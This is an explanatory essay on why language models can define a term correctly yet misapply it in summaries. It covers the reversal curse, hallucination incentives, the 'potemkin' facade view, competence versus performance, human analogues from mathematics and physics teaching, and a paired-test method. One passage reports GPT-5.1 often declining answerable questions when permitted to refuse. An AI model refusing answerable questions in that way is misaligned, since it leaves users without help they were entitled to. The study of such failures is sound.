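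Whether a model can recall a fact in reverse also depends on how it was trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80 per cent on one set of reversed facts, while Llama scored 0. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues got much better results on reversed facts by training models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact.

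#### What "landscaping" means in court

American judges often interpret a contract or statute by asking what its words mean to ordinary speakers. In an insurance case, Judge Kevin Newsom asked chat models, "What is the ordinary meaning of landscaping?" *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) uses a scenario based on the case to show what a court has to settle. A contractor with insurance for his landscaping work installs an in-ground trampoline in a family's backyard, and a child is injured on it. A good definition of landscaping may not be enough to decide whether his policy covers the claim.

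Purushothama and colleagues tested GPT-4 and 14 open models on 138 insurance scenarios, asking about each in nine ways. For example, they asked whether a contractor was covered, whether he was *not* covered, and whether the model agreed or disagreed that he was. Slight changes in wording could lead the models to very different conclusions. The models' answers correlated at best moderately with those from an earlier survey of 1,338 American English speakers.

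The researchers suspect that models draw on what people say about language, in places like dictionaries and online forums, and don't reliably capture how people use it. That would explain why a model can define a term correctly and then misapply it. But their experiment mainly shows that the answers are unstable, which could have other causes. Some of the wordings contained awkward negatives, and the researchers took each model's verdict from the probabilities for its first token, so the model couldn't reason before answering.

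### Filling in what the text leaves out

A model's background knowledge can enter its summary of a text even when the text doesn't contradict that knowledge. If a report omits a detail that similar reports normally include, the model may add a likely version of it, or treat the passage as if the detail were there, because it has learned to expect it. These errors should be plausible and tend towards what is typical, and a model with a good knowledge of the subject may be especially prone to them.

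Shi and colleagues give an example in which a model summarized a news story about the death of an Irish actor called Lally. With ordinary decoding, the model wrote "Westminister actor Pat Lally died in hospital on Tuesday night aged 82". The passage they print gives no first name or age and doesn't mention Westminster. The model probably added the name and age because reports of a death usually include them. Context-aware decoding removed all three additions.

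They also used MemoTrap, a set of instructions to finish well-known sayings in an unusual way. With ordinary decoding, LLaMA-30B followed these instructions only 25.8 per cent of the time. In the printed example, the instruction asks for a quotation that begins "Better late than" and ends in "early", but the model wrote "never". Because the instruction conflicts with the habit, the test can't distinguish a model that fills a gap in the text from one that ignores what the text says.

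A cleaner test is to delete a detail and see whether the model puts it back. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) comes close to this in its work on standby redundancy. Their software deleted prepositional phrases where it could, because these often state the scope or condition that makes a definition precise. A better version would give the model the same passage with and without the phrase, and ask what the passage states instead of whether it is correct.

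### Training rewards a confident answer

None of the explanations so far accounts for why a model guesses instead of indicating that it has too little information. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the problem begins when a model learns to imitate its training text and persists because of how developers grade its answers.

Their argument about the first stage compares writing with judging. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are errors, and a model's probabilities are used to sort them. A model that can't tell the two apart will also write some errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

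share of errors in what it writes ≥ 2 × share of statements it sorts wrongly − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of possible errors, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration, which they argue is small after the first stage of training. There are far more wrong dates than right ones for a person's birthday, so V/E is tiny. Birthdays also follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if every date in the text is correct.

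In the second stage, most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right averages 0.3 points by guessing and none by admitting doubt, so it should always guess. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and the model would do better to decline. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, since adding a few separate hallucination tests would leave the incentive to guess in place.

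The birthday argument doesn't transfer well to documents, because definitions of sequence alignment appear many times in training and the paper is in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues intend their theory to cover errors about supplied text too, and mention that DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". But models process tokens instead of single letters, so miscounting letters isn't much like misreading a paper. The theory better explains why a model gives no warning with a wrong summary than why the summary gets the field wrong.

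It is also harder to decide what counts as an error in a summary than in a birthday. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala has no notion of truth based on meaning. The framework treats a statement as a fact if it belongs to the range of documents from which the training text comes. By that standard, an accurate summary of a new paper could count as a hallucination. The 2025 theory suits summaries better because it includes prompts and assumes a division into valid answers and errors, but someone still has to decide which summaries are valid.

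The second prompt in *FutureBench* permitted the model to decline, and GPT-5.1 often declined when it should have answered. With true passages about earlier events, its accuracy fell from 92.3 to 62.5 per cent, and nearly all the lost answers became refusals. With false passages, it adopted the false claim more often, with the rate rising from 42.7 to 74.8 per cent. If unwillingness to admit doubt were the whole problem, permission to decline should have turned those wrong answers into refusals. Because the prompt also told the model to put the passage first, this isn't a clean test of Kalai and colleagues' argument, but it does suggest that a model needs a way to tell when to doubt as well as permission to say so.

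### Which explanation fits which case

The best-controlled experiments usually support one explanation over the others. Everyday reports of bad summaries rarely do, mostly because nobody established what text the model had received. None of the five explanations fits Karagila's proof well, since his own question suggested the mistake. The biologist's case is invented, but anyone who encountered it would be just as unsure which explanation applied.

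| Case | Explanation that fits best | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract questions that a definition corrected, from Wu and Xiao | The decisive passage was missing | The usual meaning filled its place, so two causes worked together |
| Contract errors that remained after the definition | Can't tell | Learned meanings, missing links to other clauses or faulty questions |
| Codebooks with swapped labels | Learned meanings outweighed the text | The odd prompt confused the model |
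| GPT-4o's ABAB poem | Different questions drew different answers | The neighbouring rhymes pulled the model off course |
| Insurance answers that changed with the wording, from Purushothama and colleagues | Different questions drew different answers | Trouble with negatives, or no chance to reason |
| Standby redundancy, from Ejaz and colleagues | The model filled a gap | It applied a lenient standard |
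| Patel's article, which ChatGPT couldn't open | The text was missing, and the model answered anyway | Little else; it isn't a misreading |
| Bednar's healthcare summaries | The model filled gaps with typical points | It mixed up several articles |
| Wierda's pension paper | Can't tell | Learned associations, missing pages or gap-filling |
| Karagila's proof | A leading question | Training that rewards agreement, or weak knowledge of the concept |
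| The biologist's paper | Can't tell | Learned associations with "alignment", or a paper that didn't fully reach the model |

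## What a correct definition proves about understanding

A correct definition is good evidence that a model will define similar terms correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model scoring 95 per cent on a random sample of exam questions should score about the same on another sample from the same exam. But people usually expect more from a definition. If a colleague can explain what sequence alignment is, we assume she would recognise a paper about it.

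The biologist's model explained the term correctly but then described the paper as a contribution to AI safety. Researchers disagree about what this shows. The model may never have understood the term, or it may have understood it but been unable to show it in the summary. Some philosophers think this choice is too crude, because understanding has parts and degrees. Wu and Xiao offer a simpler explanation for some errors: the writer relied on knowledge the model never had.

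### The definition as a facade

Mancoridis and colleagues begin with how we judge other software. If a program detects disease in X-rays, nobody concludes that it understands vision. We trust it with similar X-rays and worry when the images change. But we do conclude that chat models understand concepts, because they pass exams that work well on people. The potemkin argument is that those exams detect human misunderstandings but may miss other kinds.

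The paper compares potemkins with hallucinations. A reader can expose a false fact by looking it up, but looking up a correct definition only confirms it. To see the problem, the reader has to compare the definition with what the model does next, and most users have no reason to do this.

In Harvard's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Keyon Vafa, one of the paper's authors, describes an AI system that had no stable map of Manhattan and in effect redrew its map at every turn. He thinks such systems memorise a great many rules and apply them, which looks purposeful until two rules clash. If he is right, a model produces a definition from those rules, not from a concept that will also guide its summary.

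Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, made a related case in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM, 2025). He discussed a study by Apple researchers that tested models on logic puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs between pegs. Iman Mirzadeh, who co-led the study, told Marcus that the models did no better when the researchers gave them the solution algorithm and they only had to follow the steps. This resembles a correct definition followed by a wrong use, except that the researchers, not the models, supplied the correct statement.

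Marcus concedes that people also have limits, which weakens the argument. Ten discs take at least 1,023 moves, and a solver who got each move right 99.9 per cent of the time would finish without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time (0.999¹⁰²³). A person who fully understood the algorithm could easily lose track. Mirzadeh replies that the case doesn't depend on people having no limits, because he thinks the models' written reasoning shows a process that isn't logical. The written reasoning is better evidence than the final score, but someone has to interpret it.

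The best reply to the facade view is that models have produced correct solutions to open problems in mathematics. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus acknowledge this in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, even though they argue that people confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. To prove a new result, a model has to apply definitions correctly, often dozens of times, to objects that no textbook discusses, which it can't do by reciting the definitions.

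The facade view is therefore hard to defend as a claim about everything a model can define, but it remains plausible for particular concepts. Success in number theory doesn't show that a model can correctly use slant rhyme or a contract's definition of "Term", and on the potemkin benchmark, models used some concepts much better than others.

### A competence that the task hides

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, how someone uses it on a given occasion. The distinction goes back to Noam Chomsky's 1965 work on grammar. Chaz Firestone, a psychologist, argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that comparisons between people and machines should respect it. A machine, like a person, may fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

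Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction between performance and competence so that it doesn't depend on a human idea of knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and panic can make a competent student perform badly. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers suspect cheating when a model succeeds but treat its failures as evidence that it lacks competence.

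*Agentic Large Language Models* treats these as opposite errors. The 2026 book-length work uses the primatologist Frans de Waal's word "anthropodenial" for dismissing an ability because it doesn't appear in a familiar human form. Its example is a test of whether a model can tell what a character in a story falsely believes. A model without chat training may be unable to answer in the required format but still give the right continuation a higher probability.

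#### Two ways of asking the same thing

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how much the form of a test matters. They use "task demand" to mean a challenge in a test that is unrelated to the ability the test is supposed to measure. They tested each of 13 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, in a more demanding and a less demanding way.

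| Ability | More demanding test | Less demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a pattern of digits | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of listed answers |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and the tempting answer |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Answer a question about which word comes next | Read off the probability of the word |
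| Recognising a grammatical sentence | Say which of two sentences is more correct | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

Models generally did better on the less demanding tests, and the gap tended to be smaller in larger models. The link with size was statistically significant for digits, word prediction and grammar, though only just for grammar (p = 0.046). Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten stages of its training. Both abilities they followed, digits and word prediction, appeared earlier on the less demanding test.

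Easier conditions didn't always reveal a hidden ability. For example, if a chair and a coat together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, the coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. On problems like this, the larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer even when the researchers only compared the probabilities of the answers.

If the trend with size continues, simple demands of this kind should explain few of the errors that today's best models make. This is an extrapolation, because Hu and Frank used small models with no chat training. Harder demands, such as the arithmetic in the potemkin benchmark's game theory tasks, could still matter. But the models also misclassified more than a quarter of the examples, and few questions seem much simpler than whether an example fits a named concept.

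#### Too little computation, or two mechanisms at once

Besides task demands, Millière and Rathkopf describe another obstacle, a limit on how much computation a model can do before it answers. They cite an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before choosing a word. It was given a sentence to complete about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars, and who "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". With few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and with more it favoured "glow sticks", the correct answer. The same model gave both answers, so the wrong one was poor evidence that it couldn't solve the problem.

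The third obstacle is interference. Researchers trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. A network could develop a general method and still do badly on new sums, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered with the method. It improved once further training removed those answers.

The biologist's case may be another example, with the learned association between "alignment" and AI safety as the competing process. That is a guess until someone shows that both processes were active. Even if the guess is right, the summary is no more useful to the biologist.

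### When the defence becomes an excuse

A model's defender can find a circumstance to blame for almost any failure, such as length when the model misreads a long paper or lack of context when it misreads a short one. Millière and Rathkopf therefore set two conditions. A demand is genuine if it lowers performance, and it is auxiliary if it is conceptually independent of the ability the test is meant to measure.

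Hu and Frank make a similar distinction in arithmetic. Larger numbers make a test harder, but handling them is part of doing arithmetic. Putting the same sum in a story adds difficulty of a different kind, because the model must also understand the story. A model that fails only on larger numbers is worse at arithmetic than one that doesn't, so its failure can't be excused as an effect of the test.

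These conditions excuse some of the benchmark errors but not others. Avoiding repeated numbers in a payoff table is independent of Pareto optimality, so an error can fairly be blamed on failing to do it. But a model that can't count syllables can't tell which poems are haikus, even if it can recite the rule. If every step in applying a definition counts as auxiliary, the only competence left is stating the definition, and nobody disputed that models can do that.

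The biologist's summary fails for the same reason. Describing the paper mostly means working out which kind of alignment it is about. The paper's length would excuse the mistake only if the model got the field right when given a shorter version.

Researchers sometimes disagree about which abilities are independent of each other. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as working out how ABC becomes ABE and changing MNO in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues answered that the new version required counting letter positions, which the models couldn't do reliably without a programming tool.

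Millière and Rathkopf favor the second interpretation. They note that people also have to keep track of positions but can look back at the shuffled alphabet. That is reasonable, but one could also argue that the puzzle is meant to test whether you can find your way around an unfamiliar order. The two conditions don't settle this, because the disagreement is about what "reasoning by analogy" includes.

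*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) studies questions about what the characters in a story believe. A language model turns the story into a structured list of events, and conventional software then tracks who is where and what has moved. Turning the story into events accounted for a substantial share of the improvement on these questions, and reliable tracking accounted for most of the rest. The remaining gap between models and people in reasoning about beliefs was much smaller than earlier tests had suggested.

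This is the defence at its strongest, because the researchers identified the demand, removed it, and measured the gap that remained. The models' reasoning about beliefs still fell short of people's. Without an experiment like this, the claim that the task hid the ability is only a hypothesis.

A fair comparison also has to give people and models the same help. In one dispute about grammar, people did better than language models on sentences with nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen gave models a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as people or better. The potemkin benchmark has a similar imbalance, because the psychologists saw a definition of each bias and the models didn't.

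Millière and Rathkopf also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", their term for assuming that a model lacks an ability because its method differs from ours. A network that has learned a general way to add numbers can add, even if no person would do it that way. A giant table of memorised sums wouldn't count as addition because it couldn't handle new ones.

Being unlike a human is not a fault in itself, but this is a weak objection to Mancoridis and colleagues. Although they emphasize the claim that no human would give the same combination of answers, the models in the benchmark also gave wrong answers. Millière and Rathkopf's own standard requires an ability to carry over to new cases, which is what the benchmark tests.

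### Understanding in parts and degrees

Supporters and opponents of the facade view tend to argue as if a model either understands a term or doesn't. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a misconception and uses the Apple puzzle study as an example. If thinking were all or nothing, any sizeable gap between people and models would prove that the models can't think. But people's cognitive abilities vary too, and we don't usually say that a weaker reasoner can't reason.

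*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) draws on interpretability research, which studies the computations inside models, to distinguish three levels of understanding.

Conceptual understanding comes first. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, which we can picture as positions in a space with many dimensions. A "feature" is a direction in that space that corresponds to one thing or property, however the text expresses it. A model with a feature for sequence alignment would connect the term "sequence alignment" with a diagram of matched DNA letters and with a description that never uses the term.

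At the next level, which Beckmann and Queloz call understanding of the state of the world, the model links features through facts and tracks changes in those facts. The most demanding level is principled understanding, in which the model stops relying on separately memorised facts and finds a "circuit", a small piece of internal computation, that connects them. The networks that replaced memorised answers with a general method for clock arithmetic are a simple example.

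On this account, a correct definition and a bad summary needn't contradict each other. A model might have a good feature for sequence alignment but fail to track what this paper is about. A model that misjudges haikus might connect the word with Japan, nature and the numbers 5, 7 and 5, yet have no general procedure for applying the rule to a poem. Beckmann and Queloz don't discuss these cases, but their levels fit them well.

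The main objection to this account is that it fits too easily. If any mixture of right and wrong answers can count as partial understanding, the account predicts nothing. To be useful, it has to specify in advance which level of understanding a task requires, and researchers then have to examine the model's internals to see whether the model has it. Millière and Rathkopf caution that this examination is difficult, because researchers can find a feature or circuit in a large network that contributes little to what the network does.

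A correct definition doesn't show a model's level of understanding, because the model could write it from a general grasp of the concept or reproduce a sentence that appears in hundreds of textbooks. Asking for an unusual wording would make plain copying less likely, but the model could still paraphrase a memorised sentence.

### Knowledge that the writer took for granted

Wu and Xiao's explanation of contract errors doesn't depend on a theory of understanding. They borrow it from the psychologists Herbert Clark and Gregory Murphy, who wrote in 1982 about how speakers design what they say for a particular audience. Speakers rely on common ground, the knowledge they believe they share with their listeners. Members of a community can take for granted whatever the community knows, so two surgeons, for example, don't explain their abbreviations to each other.

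A language model is an unusual reader because it knows how words are generally used, as almost every writer does, but may share little else with the writer. A model that hasn't seen a contract's list of "Trademarks" can understand trademarks very well and still answer wrongly, as a trademark lawyer might. The wrong answer is then evidence that the model hadn't read the list, but very little evidence about how well it understands trademarks.

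Wu and Xiao distinguish several situations that call for different remedies. If the usual meaning supports the wrong answer, the reader needs the source definition and its scope. If the general idea is right but its boundary is unknown, as when a contract covers only some products, the reader needs the list of covered products. If the missing fact is outside the definition, supplying the definition won't help. They didn't assign their questions to these situations, so nobody knows how common each one is.

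There is strong evidence that missing definitions caused the errors on the synthetic questions, where supplying the source definition corrected most of them. In the main contract test, supplying it corrected only about half of the errors, so missing definitions can't be the whole explanation.

Wu and Xiao also distinguish following a definition from recognising that one is missing, and found that models were much better at following. They compare the problem to a teacher who rechecks only the answers where a student hesitated, and so misses the student's confident mistakes. Recognising that a definition is missing is arguably part of understanding a word. If so, a lack of common ground excuses a model's wrong answer but doesn't excuse giving it confidently.

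If the model received the whole paper, its correct definition of "sequence alignment" doesn't excuse the biologist's summary, since the paper uses the term in its usual sense.

### People who define a concept and can't use it

All of these positions compare models with people, and Mancoridis and colleagues rely on the comparison most. They write that a person who can clearly define a haiku has understood haikus. Research on teaching gives good reason to doubt that the same is true of harder concepts.

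#### What "continuous" means to students

In *Concept Image and Concept Definition in Mathematics* (1981), David Tall and Shlomo Vinner separate the words that specify a concept, which they call the concept definition, from everything else a person associates with it, which they call the concept image. The image includes mental pictures, familiar examples and habits of calculation. Different parts of it come to mind on different occasions, and the person may not notice that two parts contradict each other if they don't come to mind together.

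Tall and Vinner asked 41 students with good school grades in mathematics which of several functions were continuous. One was 1/x, defined for every x except zero. Mathematicians count it as continuous because it is continuous at every point where it has a value, but 35 of the students said it wasn't. Typical reasons were that the graph isn't in one piece or that the function has no value at zero.

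The students seem to have judged by the everyday sense of "continuous", which suggests an unbroken line. A model that reads a redefined word in its usual meaning does much the same. But Tall and Vinner didn't first establish that these students could state the formal definition of continuity, so the result shows how strong the image was but not that it overrode a definition the students knew.

*Surprises from Mathematics Education Research* (Edwards and Ward, 2004) draws on interviews with undergraduates studying real analysis and abstract algebra, where almost every proof begins from a definition. Many of the students didn't use definitions as mathematicians do, even when they could state and explain them correctly. Some didn't turn to the definition even when they had no other apparent way to proceed. The interviews involved few students, so they show that this failure happens but can't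 show how common it is.

#### Newton's third law

In 1992, David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test of Newton's ideas about force that requires no calculation. The wrong options express common misconceptions, such as the belief that in a collision a heavy truck pushes a small car harder than the car pushes the truck. The two forces are equal by Newton's third law.

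Hestenes reported in *Who Needs Physics Education Research!?* (1998) that nearly 80 per cent of students could state Newton's third law at the start of an introductory course, but fewer than 15 per cent fully understood it at the end, as measured by the Force Concept Inventory. If these were the same students, at least four in five of those who could state the law couldn't apply it consistently. Part of the difference arises because full understanding is a much stricter test than stating the law in a sentence, but the result is still a clear case of people who could state a law without being able to use it.

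When Eric Mazur gave the inventory to his physics students at Harvard, one asked whether she should answer according to what he had taught or by the way she thought about these things. She evidently had two sets of answers and could tell them apart.

Teaching can narrow the gap. Richard Hake compared results from 6,542 students in 62 courses in 1998, most of them using the inventory. He measured how much of the possible improvement each class achieved:

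gain = (average score after − average score before) / (100 − average score before)

Fourteen traditional courses averaged a gain of 0.23, and 48 courses in which students regularly worked on problems and got immediate feedback averaged 0.48. A class that started at 40 per cent would finish at about 54 per cent with the first gain and 69 per cent with the second. The courses weren't assigned at random, so better teachers or keener students may explain some of the difference.

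#### Knowledge that stays unused

Educational psychologists call knowledge inert if a person can produce it on request but doesn't think of it when it would help. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak studied this with a puzzle about a tumour. Strong rays would destroy both the tumour and the healthy tissue around it, while weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions.

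Some participants read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once before they tried the puzzle. About 10 per cent solved it without the story, about 30 per cent after reading the story, and about 75 per cent when they were also given a hint that the story might help. Most of those who read the story had the idea they needed, but many connected it with the puzzle only after the hint.

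### How the two kinds of failure compare

These studies undermine one step in the potemkin argument and support another. A correct definition doesn't reliably show that a person can use a concept, at least in mathematics and physics, so models aren't alone in defining a term correctly and then misusing it. On the other hand, the inventory works because people go wrong in a few predictable ways, which can be written into the answer options. Mancoridis and colleagues assume the same about human misunderstanding. Their framework could still work if it started with a better test than a definition.

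Inert knowledge is the closest human parallel to a bad summary. Someone who asks for a summary doesn't tell the model which definition matters, just as nobody told the puzzle's readers to think of the general. But inert knowledge is a poor parallel to the benchmark's classification task, because those questions named the concept, which amounts to giving the hint, and the models still made many mistakes.

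The concepts also differ. Students struggle with continuity and force because these conflict with years of ordinary experience. An ABAB rhyme scheme doesn't, and a person who could explain it could usually complete a verse. Some of the benchmark's other concepts are harder, and without human scores we can't tell how much of the error rate is specific to models.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes the risk of judging models against an idealised human, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". Researchers may treat a person's mistakes as lapses but a model's as proof of incapacity. The paper also considers that human performance may be a fairly good guide to human competence, in which case researchers should count people's mistakes too. Either way, they have to give people and models the same test under matching conditions.

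People's errors also seem to be more consistent than models' errors. A student who thinks that heavier objects push harder will usually apply that belief from one question to the next, whereas GPT-4o supplied a rhyme and then denied that it rhymed. But Tall and Vinner's students could hold conflicting ideas, and many of the errors in Wu and Xiao's synthetic test were stable.

None of the human studies asked people to summarise a document, so they don't show how often people make the biologist's kind of error. Someone who could define sequence alignment seems very unlikely to read a whole paper about it and think it was about AI safety, though a tired reader who had seen only the word "alignment" in the title might make that mistake.

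### Observations that would favour one position

The positions make different predictions about what should happen when the conditions change.

| Position | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The definition is a facade | Errors persist when the text is complete, the task is simple and the model has room to reason | The model uses the concept correctly in many unfamiliar cases |
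| The task hides a competence | Errors disappear when researchers remove a demand they named in advance | Errors remain after they remove it |
| Understanding has parts and degrees | Evidence from inside the model predicts which tasks it will fail | The failures follow no order that the internal evidence predicts |
| The model lacked common ground | The source definition corrects the error, and experts without it make the same mistake | The error remains with the definition in view, or experts avoid it without the definition |

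More than one of these explanations could be true of the same model. Lack of common ground has the best support for redefined words in the synthetic test, because nearly all the errors disappeared when the model had the source definition. It has almost no support for rhyme schemes and haikus, because poets use these terms in the same sense as the model's own definitions.

The facade view and the hidden-competence view are hardest to separate when a model improves with more reasoning. A defender of hidden competence will say the reasoning brought out an ability the model already had. A critic can answer that the model built the missing ability by writing down its definition and working through it. Comparing unfamiliar examples with and without written reasoning wouldn't settle the matter, because both sides expect scores to rise. Internal evidence might settle it. If the model represented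 the right answer before it wrote any reasoning, and changing that representation changed the answer, then the model already had the competence.

The most useful missing evidence is a comparison with people. Researchers could ask people to define the 32 benchmark concepts, then have those who define each one correctly do the same tasks as the models, with the same instructions. If those people also misclassified about a quarter of the examples, the models' errors would be little evidence of a special failure of understanding. If they misclassified one in twenty, the comparison would support the claim that models misunderstand concepts in ways people don't.

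## How to test for the problem and what a user can check

Anyone with a set of documents can use a paired test to measure how well a model's correct definitions predict accurate summaries. The tester asks the same model to define each term and, separately, to describe a document that uses it, then counts how often a wrong description accompanies a correct definition.

### Running a paired test

The test should start with a set of terms that mixes words used in their usual meaning, common words that a document redefines, and words with a well-known meaning in another field, such as "alignment". The set should also include some obscure terms, because the test needs a fair number of wrong definitions for comparison. Each term should have its own document if possible. Otherwise one difficult contract can produce the same error a dozen times. Wu and Xiao accounted for this by resampling whole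 contracts instead of single questions when they calculated the uncertainty in their contract results.

Someone who knows the documents then writes the answer key before seeing any of the model's output. For each term, the key lists its usual meaning, its meaning in the document and the document's field.

Next, the tester asks the model to define the term in a new chat, with memory switched off and no document attached. The grader marks the definition against the term's usual meaning, even if the document uses the term differently, because the model can't be expected to give any other meaning without the document.

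To test the description, the tester opens another new chat and pastes in the document. Asking for a summary is closest to what people do, but the summary may never mention the term. Asking what the term means in the document gets the model to address it, but also hints that the term matters. It is best to do both, in separate chats, and report the results separately.

Summaries are harder to grade than short answers. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) used a method that would work here too. They split each answer into single-fact claims and compared every claim with its sources, using five labels: clearly supported, vaguely supported, supported by one source but not another, contradicted, and absent. In a paired test, a description could count as wrong if the document contradicts a claim about the term or the field, or contains no basis for it. Two people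 should grade each answer without knowing how the model did on the other half of the pair, because a grader who has just read an excellent definition may grade the summary too leniently.

The last step is to repeat every test in two ways, following a distinction that *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) borrows from the design of psychological tests. Test-retest reliability means that the same prompt gets the same answer on separate runs. Parallel-forms reliability means that the answers agree across versions of the prompt that differ only in irrelevant details. A model could do well on the first and badly on the second, for instance by describing a contract correctly every time until the tester changes the names of the companies.

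### The rate to calculate

The main result is the share of wrong descriptions among the terms that the model defined correctly:

P(description wrong | definition right) = terms with a right definition and a wrong description / terms with a right definition

The vertical bar means "given that". Mancoridis and colleagues calculated the same kind of rate for short examples, then doubled it for yes-or-no questions. The rate alone can't show whether a correct definition makes a correct description more likely, so the tester should compare it with the overall rate of wrong descriptions.

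Suppose a model defines 180 of 200 terms correctly and misdescribes 40 of 200 documents, one per term. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, it will misdescribe a fifth of the documents whose terms it defined correctly, which is 36, and a fifth of those whose terms it got wrong, which is 4. So 36 screenshots of a good definition beside a bad summary would not by themselves show any special link between the two.

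The same totals are compatible with other splits.

| How the 40 wrong descriptions fall | Among 180 right definitions | Among 20 wrong definitions |
|---|---|---|
| As many as possible go with wrong definitions | 20 (11%) | 20 (100%) |
| The errors are unrelated | 36 (20%) | 4 (20%) |
| All go with right definitions | 40 (22%) | 0 (0%) |

When a user asks for a definition first, a pass lowers the risk of a bad description from 20 to 11 per cent in the top row, leaves it unchanged in the middle row and raises it slightly in the bottom row. Even the most favourable split leaves 20 mismatches, because this model gets too few definitions wrong for a definition question to be a very good filter.

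When nearly all the definitions are right, the overall rate is a weak comparison because both figures cover mostly the same terms. The rate among wrong definitions separates the three rows much better, but here it depends on only 20 terms. If 4 of the 20 descriptions are wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 42 per cent. Mancoridis and colleagues found that 94.2 per cent of definitions were correct. At that rate, a set of 200 terms would contain about 12 wrong definitions, which is too few for a reliable estimate. The test includes obscure terms to produce more wrong definitions.

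### What an average score hides

Benchmarks normally report averages. The model in the example would score 90 per cent for definitions and 80 per cent for descriptions. All three rows of the table fit those scores, so nobody could work out the number of mismatches from a leaderboard that listed only the two scores.

An average error rate over repeated answers doesn't show whether a model gets the same documents wrong each time, which a user needs to know to choose a remedy. For example, two models might each misdescribe documents 20 per cent of the time in a test of 200 documents. The first gets the same 40 wrong on every attempt, while the second has a 20 per cent chance of error on any document at each attempt. Asking five times and taking the majority answer would cut the second model's error rate to about 6 per cent but leave the first model's unchanged.

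*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently models answer easy questions. The test has 544 prompts in families of four close variants. One prompt shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and across the variants in a family, their scores averaged 85.8 per cent and ranged from 80.5 to 92.4.

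A drop of about this size would occur even if errors were scattered at random. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time would then get four answers in a row right only 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴). But someone who relies on the model for a whole day's work needs many right answers in a row, so the lower figure is closer to their experience.

The same five models scored 100 per cent when one success in several tries was enough. They could solve the problems, but not reliably, which is similar to defining a term correctly and then misusing it. This is only indirect evidence about documents, though. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the set is harder for models than easy questions in general. And 73 per cent of the wrong answers were on visual perception, which most summaries don't require and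 where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

### Published results trail the models people use

A paired test also goes out of date, usually before anyone reads it. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how far academic tests lag behind the best available models. It covered papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning, and compared the strongest model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. The comparison used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

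The median gap across 12,668 papers was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year, so it is larger by the time a paper comes out and a reader finds it.

The exact figure is uncertain because only 18.4 per cent of the papers available in full gave a test date, and the researchers had to estimate the date for the rest. For the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was just 3.52 points. Researchers who record the date may also take more care to test a recent model, so the true median could well lie between the two figures.

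Missing settings are as much of a problem as missing dates. Among full papers on models that can reason before answering, 21.2 per cent disclosed whether reasoning was on. In the software engineering test, GPT-5.2 accepted twice as many correct definitions with reasoning as without it, so a result that omits this setting is hard to interpret. Just over half of the abstracts also presented their conclusions as applying to "AI" in general instead of the models tested.

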